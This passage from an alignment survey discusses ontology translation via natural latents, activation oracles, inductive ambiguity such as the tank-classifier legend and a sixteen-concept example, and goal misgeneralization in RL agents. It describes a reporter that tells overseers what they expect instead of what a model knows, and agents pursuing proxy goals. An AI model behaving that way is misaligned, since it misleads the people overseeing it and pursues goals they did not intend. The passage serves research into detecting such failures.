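If Bob's variable meets the first condition, Alice's natural latent must be a function of it. When the value of Bob's variable is fixed, *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent, so Alice's latent calculated from *X*<sub>1</sub> is independent of her latent calculated from *X*<sub>2</sub>. But the two calculations always give the same answer, and a quantity can be independent of an exact copy of itself only if it doesn't vary. Alice's latent therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's variable.

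Given mediation, redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob can use *X*<sub>1</sub> as his hidden variable, because *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent given *X*<sub>1</sub>. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub> alone. Bob could also use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so her variable must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> alone as well.

The theorem's conclusion holds approximately when its conditions hold approximately. In one example, someone flips a biased coin 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, and repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The two batches nearly always have the same majority. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem implies that someone who knows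 the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that majority.

Another of their examples is temperature, the subject of de Blanc's original case. In a gas at equilibrium, any moderately sized portion gives almost the same estimate of the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the details of widely separated portions are nearly independent. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. This helps de Blanc's agent, because a quantum model that fully explains how the portions are related must contain enough information to recover the temperature.

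The theorem assumes, however, that the two models share the observables, which may not be true in his case. In the gas example, the observables are the detailed states of each portion. If the old model describes those states by the positions of atoms, the new model may not contain them. One would then have to start from something both models predict, such as instrument readings, and check that the theorem's conditions still hold.

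The theorem also proves only that a translation exists. The translation could be extremely complicated, in which case a complexity penalty would favor Christiano's human simulator over his direct translator. Many sets of observables also have no natural latent. An exact one exists only if the observables share some quantity and are independent once its value is known. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the agents that want to communicate to find out which words refer to natural latents. Nobody has shown that "happiness" or "consent" meets the conditions as well as temperature does.

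### Experiments on trained networks

Wentworth and Lorell take the similarity of neural networks' internal representations as evidence that concepts converge. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis in 2024, which is that networks represent the world in increasingly similar ways as they grow, even when some learn from images and others from text. If this hypothesis is true, de Blanc's third condition would often apply, because different learned models would be nearly isomorphic.

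Work from 2026 has made the evidence look weaker. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) corrected the usual similarity scores because larger networks tend to score higher by chance. According to the summary in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the trend toward greater overall similarity largely disappeared after the correction. Networks still became more alike in which inputs were nearest neighbors, but not in the distances between inputs. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) replies that the correction itself can remove the overall trend because of how it handles the best match among many layers, so whether networks converge beyond local neighborhoods remains an open question.

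*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports that networks with random weights scored 0.864 on a standard similarity measure, while trained networks scored only 0.612. Much of the similarity therefore comes from shared architecture rather than from anything the networks learned about the world. The trained models, which had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters, agreed most in the early stages of processing a problem and on the problems they failed to solve.

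If two networks agree on which concepts are close together, such as "cat" and "dog", a few known matches between them may help to find others, which could still help with translation. But these studies mostly compare networks with each other, and a translation for human goals has to map a network's concepts to human ones.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines such a translation for a simple case, in which each ontology describes any course of events by a list of numbers, one for each feature. A "linear ontology translation" is a fixed matrix that turns the AI's list into the human's list for every course of events. Like de Blanc's φ, it is a matrix that maps one ontology to another, but it has to reproduce the human's features directly, so it can't reverse them as in the case of the sealed coin. But checking whether a matrix qualifies requires knowing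 what the human's features would be in every case, including cases that people can't judge.

The closest thing to a working reporter is the activation oracle, a language model trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. *Activation Oracles* (2025) found that such oracles can answer kinds of questions substantially different from those in their training. They could also report information that a model had acquired through fine-tuning and that was absent from the text it was processing, although the oracles' training had included no activations from fine-tuned models. This is evidence for translation, since an oracle can't get such information by reading the text.

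Other tests are harder to interpret. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle can often reconstruct the surrounding text from the activations and then answer from the text alone. Its answers may be as good as a true translator's, but they show only what any reader could have inferred from the text. This closely resembles the human simulator, and it arises in ordinary experiments, not just in a hypothetical scenario with a thief and a rigged camera.

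An oracle also gives no sign of how certain its answers are. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) quotes the developers' observation that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low. Sampling several answers and keeping only those that mostly agree reduces the number of invented answers. It can't expose a reporter that reliably gives the answer a human would expect, because that reporter's answers would agree too.

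## Inductive ambiguity

An agent can learn the wrong goal even if its world model never changes. Inductive ambiguity occurs when several generalizations fit the value-labelled training data but disagree about new cases. In the diamond example, the nuclear model no longer contained the carbon atoms that the labels referred to. In inductive ambiguity, the agent's model contains the intended concept, along with others that fit the labels equally well.

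Soares imagines a training set that gives high ratings to real cases of happy people and low ratings to real cases of pointless suffering. The intended concept fits these data, but so does a simpler one, that human-shaped things are valuable when they proclaim happiness. A system that learned the simpler concept might build animatronic figures. Programmers could prevent this by including a smiling figure with a low rating, but Soares thinks they could easily leave it out because the point seems too obvious to state. More data of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity, just as it doesn't when many goals fit one person's behavior.

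The gap matters more for an agent that maximizes than for one that only classifies. Soares imagines possible outcomes along three axes: the number of human-shaped things that look happy, their average size, and their average moral worth. Nearly all human experience falls in a small region where such things are about two metres tall and have moral worth, so the training data do too. But the highest numbers occur where the things are small and have little moral worth. An agent that maximizes only the number will therefore move outside the region the training data cover.

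Programmers also cannot list every dimension that matters. In a 2002 experiment that Soares cites, an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design an oscillating circuit instead used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio, which amplified signals from nearby machines. None of the researchers had considered that possibility.

Yudkowsky had made the underlying point by counting possible concepts in an essay on the site Read the Sequences. There are 2<sup>65,536</sup> possible black-and-white images with 65,536 pixels, and each way of dividing these images into positive and negative ones is a possible concept. To identify one concept from labels alone, a learner would need a label for every possible image. Anything that learns from fewer examples relies on an inductive bias, a built-in preference for some concepts over others. Yudkowsky was criticizing an early proposal by Hibbard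 to train machines to recognize human happiness and then use the result as the values of more intelligent machines. Hibbard has since acknowledged the flaw.

### The tank classifier

The usual illustration is a story about tanks. As Soares tells it, someone photographed empty woods on a sunny day and woods with hidden tanks on the next day, which was cloudy. A program trained on some of the pictures classified the rest extremely well because they came from the same two days, but it did badly on new pictures because it had learned to detect brightness.

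The events in the tank story probably never happened. In 2016, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, cited the same 1992 source as Soares, but in its version the network has to distinguish Soviet tanks from American ones. The blog post *Detecting Tanks* quotes the 1992 source, which calls the story a "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects many contradictory versions. In some the program detects the weather, in others the angle of the shadows or a difference in how two rolls of film were developed. The essay traces the story to a speculative question about early research, which Edward Fredkin probably asked at a conference in the 1960s. The researchers had in fact built their dataset to avoid the problem.

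A similar mistake does seem to have happened in Tom Dietterich's laboratory. He told Taylor and colleagues that his group had prepared microscope slides of different types of bugs on different days. A classifier learned to tell the bugs apart with remarkable accuracy by the size of the bubbles in the slides.

In the tank story, somebody notices the failure by trying new pictures. Soares warns that a mistake about values could be both dangerous and hard to notice, so researchers would like the learner to recognize the ambiguity in advance. According to *Inductive ambiguity*, a wiki entry by Yudkowsky, a person looking at the labelled photographs might see that they could illustrate tanks, sunny days or bright pictures, and would ask which was meant.

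### Sixteen concepts that fit

A small example shows how far a machine can get by comparing the concepts that fit. The agent describes each case by five yes-or-no features, and only one of them varies in training:

| Case | Human-shaped | Brain | Calm wind | Low elevation | Smiling | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happy person (training) | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | good |
| Suffering person (training) | yes | yes | yes | yes | no | bad |
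| Animatronic figure | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | ? |
| Happy person in a gale | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | ? |

If the agent considers only conjunctions, meaning lists of features that a good case must have, the list has to include "smiling", or the suffering people would count as good. It can include or omit each of the other four features, since every training case has them all. This leaves 2<sup>4</sup> = 16 concepts that fit the data perfectly, from "smiling" alone to all five features together.

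Eight of the 16 concepts require a brain and eight don't, so they split evenly over the animatronic figure. The agent can detect from this disagreement that its data don't settle the case. But the concepts also split 8 to 8 over the happy person in a gale and over a happy person on a mountain, so the agent can't tell from the count that brains matter more than wind. Soares worried about this problem. He imagined a system that spends its first week asking about wind patterns and its second asking about differences in elevation, and gets to brains long after the programmers have lost interest.

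Preferring simple concepts doesn't resolve the ambiguity. If each additional feature halves a concept's prior weight, the probability that a good case needs a brain falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and so does the probability that it needs calm air.

Four questions are enough to identify the right concept here, one for each unvaried feature. With a thousand such features, an agent that asked about them one at a time would need a thousand questions. It could ask far fewer by changing several features at once. If only one feature matters, the agent can halve the number of candidates with each question and find it in about ten. But the operator would then have to judge cases that differ from ordinary life in hundreds of ways, and those judgments may not be reliable.

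### Learning concepts the way people do

Children learn words from a few examples without asking about irrelevant details such as the wind, so one remedy is to copy how they learn. MIRI's January 2015 text mentioned only the hope that some compact rule might pick out the most likely or most surprising ambiguities. In the LessWrong discussion of the paper, Sotala replied that identifying ambiguities is a classic question in concept-learning research and pointed to a 2011 paper by Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. Soares agreed and added references to Sotala and Tenenbaum. MIRI announced a further revision in May 2016 for a workshop on the ethics of AI.

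Tenenbaum gives the example of a child who sees three different horses and hears the word "horse" each time. The word could mean all horses, all horses except Clydesdales, or all animals. If it meant all animals, three random examples would be unlikely to all be horses, so the data favor the two narrower meanings. The child's prior favors "all horses" and "all animals", because words usually refer to coherent categories. "All horses" is therefore the only meaning favored by both the data and the prior.

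The same reasoning gives a mixed result for the five features. If the good examples are random draws from the concept, and all combinations of features are equally common, then adding a feature to the list of requirements halves the number of cases that fit. This doubles the probability of drawing the one kind of good case the agent keeps seeing. After five good examples, the odds that a brain is required have risen from even to 32 to 1, and so have the odds that calm wind is required. The agent won't build animatronic figures, but it also won't value happy people on windy days. The examples also weren't really random draws from everything the programmers value, because the programmers took them from the places where people live.

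So the prior has to distinguish brains from wind, which requires some knowledge of what people care about. Sotala was right that the problem is old, but a theory of how people learn concepts solves it only if the agent also has something like a person's expectations.

Soares suggested that a sufficiently intelligent system may already know enough about people to answer the question, and that the hard part would be designing it to use this knowledge correctly. In a comment on *Inductive ambiguity*, Christiano likewise argued that a moderately sophisticated reasoner could predict what a human would say about two proposed classifications. He concluded that the problem concerns the system's motivation more than its ability to do induction. A reply in the same discussion accepted that easier inferences can guide harder ones, but objected that a system that uses induction to learn what a "user"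 is and wants can't assume it already knows these things whenever it makes a basic induction.

A more recent proposal is to infer the missing preferences from those a learner already knows. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, calls the task of predicting all of someone's values from a limited sample the "value generalization problem". He argues that human values have a rational structure in which some values generate others. For example, a learner that knows people want friends who understand them could infer that a smiling figure without a brain wouldn't meet that preference. This could separate brains from wind without asking the operator, but only if people's values are as orderly as the argument requires, and Sotala's cases of phobia and addiction suggest that they often aren't.

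### Learners that ask or abstain

Taylor and colleagues surveyed existing methods that might detect such ambiguities and consult the user only when necessary:

| Method | What it does with an ambiguous case | What it guarantees | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian classifier | gives it an uncertain probability | nothing in general | variables that capture the right distinctions |
| Active learner | requests labels that rule out some hypotheses | limits on the number of labels it needs | simple hypotheses, or test cases from a known distribution |
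| Conformal predictor | gives a set of possible labels | the set contains the true label about, say, 95% of the time | cases whose order makes no difference |
| KWIK learner ("knows what it knows") | abstains, and a human supplies the label | a limited number of abstentions and, under certain conditions, no critical errors | a simple set of hypotheses that includes a correct one |

A Bayesian classifier could handle the ambiguity in the tank story if it had a variable for how much light levels matter. The photographs would not determine that variable's value, so the classifier would be uncertain how to label an American tank in the sun. But someone has to make sure the classifier has this variable, which is difficult in practice. Neural networks don't show this kind of uncertainty by default and are often overconfident.

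An active learner might ask the user to label the picture of an American tank in the sun, and the answer would rule out the hypothesis about brightness. But *Inductive ambiguity* points out that a learner that has already learned to classify by brightness might instead show the user random patterns of pixels at intermediate light levels. The user has no idea what the patterns are for and says they aren't tanks, so the learner refines its mistaken brightness rule to count only very bright pictures as tanks.

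The entry suggests several ways to look for a different concept. A system could generate random examples of the concept it has learned and test whether it can distinguish them from the training examples. Random bright pictures would mostly contain no trees, which would show that "bright" leaves something out. The system could also block that concept and see whether it can learn another from the same data.

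Conformal prediction allows mistakes at a fixed rate. A predictor that is right 95% of the time will make about 50 mistakes in a thousand cases, and Taylor and colleagues consider even one mistake potentially unacceptable. The rate also holds only if new cases resemble the old ones. Taylor and colleagues give the example of an army that disguises its tanks once it learns about the classifier. A value learner can cause the same mismatch through its own actions, by bringing about situations that no training example covered.

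KWIK learning, which Lihong Li, Michael Littman and Thomas Walsh introduced in 2008, comes closest to what the problem needs because it doesn't assume that new cases resemble old ones. The learner keeps every plausible hypothesis and classifies a case only when they all agree. In the example with five features, each abstention eliminates at least one of the 16 concepts if the human answers correctly, so the learner abstains at most 15 times. It may need all 15 if the right concept requires every feature and the cases arrive in the least helpful order, because each answer then eliminates only one concept. With a thousand unvaried features, the limit is 2<sup>1000</sup> − 1, which is too large to be useful in practice. Taylor and colleagues note that efficient KWIK algorithms exist only for simple kinds of hypotheses, such as small finite sets.

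A KWIK learner needs a correct hypothesis in its set, just as Dewey's agent needs an adequate utility function in its pool. All 16 concepts require a smile, so when a contented person isn't smiling, the learner wrongly classifies the case as bad without asking anyone. A 2011 version of KWIK can handle some cases where no hypothesis is correct, but the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

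Abstaining is still safer than deciding by expected utility. Suppose that an agent can make 1,000 people happy or build a million smiling figures, and assigns a probability of one half to the concepts that require a brain. If each valuable thing counts as 1, building the figures without asking has an expected utility of 500,000. Asking first has an expected utility of 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 1,000,000 = 500,500. Asking adds only 500, so a delay that reduced the agent's output by about 0.1% would cancel the benefit. A KWIK learner would wait for the answer no matter how much output it lost.

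### Goal misgeneralization

Experiments with trained agents have since produced this failure many times. Researchers call it goal misgeneralization when an agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers didn't intend. In the best-known example, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by Langosco and colleagues, an agent learned to run right instead of collecting a coin.

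An agent trained in a maze showed the same confusion between an object and its position. During training, the reward was always a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. In another task, agents had to collect keys to open chests and received rewards only for the chests. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so picking up every key was sensible. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

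Unlike the tank story, these are documented results, and other researchers have replicated the coin result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that a modest change to the training data prevents the failure. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of a level later found coins anywhere in the level. Labeling one new kind of case can therefore resolve the ambiguity along a whole dimension, as in the example with 16 concepts, but here the designers knew which dimension to vary.

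*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) looks for the informative cases systematically. It divides levels into those that distinguish the true goal from a proxy and those that don't. In its version of the key task, the proxy goal rewards keys as well as chests. A level with 3 keys and 10 chests barely distinguishes the two goals, but one with 10 keys and 3 chests does, because an agent that pursues keys makes long detours. If such levels are rare, an agent can have the wrong goal and still score well on average. Minimax regret instead judges an agent by the level where it falls furthest short of the best possible score, which gives more weight to the distinguishing levels. The method needs the true reward in those levels, so it helps designers who can recognize a good outcome but don't know which cases to test.

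Sometimes whether an agent has misgeneralized depends only on what its designers intended. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trained agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, which leaves open whether the goal is yellow things or lines. An agent that follows color has the wrong goal if the designers wanted a line, but the right one if they wanted something yellow. Learning better from the training reward alone could not resolve the ambiguity, because the reward is the same in both cases.

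### Keeping several generalizations

In Armstrong's work on concept extrapolation, the learner produces several candidate goals from ambiguous labels. In the AXRP interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, he describes a dataset of faces in which every smiling face has the word "happy" written on it and every other face has "sad". A classifier could use the expression or the text. Once the system encounters smiling faces with "sad" written on them, it can no longer treat the two features as one, so it generates a candidate goal for each.

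The new images don't need value labels, because unlabelled images can show which features vary independently in practice. In Armstrong's simpler example, each picture shows one digit above another, and the two are either both 0 or both 1. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but a program could use hundreds, such as the upper left curve of a zero. If unlabelled pictures then show a 0 above a 1, the useful distinction is between top and bottom, but if they show digits with mismatched left and right halves, it is between left and right.

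This partly meets Soares's requirement that a system find the dimensions its labels don't cover, but it doesn't rank those dimensions. An agent that observed the world would see happy people in every kind of weather, so it would learn that smiling and calm wind are separate features long before it learned whether anyone cares about the wind. An agent that can build new things may also separate features that have always occurred together, and nothing in the existing data would show that they can be separated.

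Armstrong thinks the intended concept will usually be easy to find among the candidates. If an AI learns from videos of happy people, "videos of happy people" always fits the data best. But for any system with a good model of the world, he expects "actual happy people" to rank close behind, well ahead of stock prices or the moons of Jupiter. He calls this a strong belief that he hasn't proven. He also treats inductive ambiguity and ontology change as two ends of a continuum that runs from a car in a new color to a new theory of physics. He says his formalism contains cases where there are too many options to extrapolate safely.

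*CoinRun* (2023) reports a success for this approach. An agent using a concept extrapolation algorithm first trained on levels where the coin was always at the right end. It then continued training, without any reward information, on levels where the coin could be elsewhere, and correctly learned to pursue the coin. However, the game has only a few plausible goals, and one of them is a conspicuous object.

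### Ambiguity in language models

Language models have learned a great deal about what people say they value, so they could supply the prior that Soares's system lacked. They would have little trouble with the question about brains and breezes, as Christiano expected of a moderately sophisticated reasoner. It is less clear whether they notice that an instruction is ambiguous when nobody points it out. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 covers requests and words rather than labelled outcomes, so it is only indirectly relevant to value learning.

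*Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) trained models to offer several interpretations of an ambiguous request. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on examples, this raised the share of valid interpretations the models found by 8–12%, and how often they found all of them by 5–9%. The gains were consistent across three model families. The researchers had to show the models extra ambiguous requests, because unambiguous ones are more common and give a stronger and more consistent reward. Training mostly on unambiguous requests may therefore teach a model to settle on one interpretation.

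*Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. The researchers trained small language models on text in which they had replaced some words with artificial homonyms (words with several unrelated meanings) and others with artificial hypernyms (more general words, like "animal" for "dog"). The models used context to identify the intended meaning of a homonym, but the general terms remained underspecified. Soares's labels resemble the general terms. "Good" covers both happy people and happy-looking figures, and the training cases contain no context to narrow the meaning.

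Better data may not remove the difference between how people and models generalize. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) argues that even ideal training data won't make models predict words as people do if the models generalize from it differently. It notes that people make broader predictions based on meaning.
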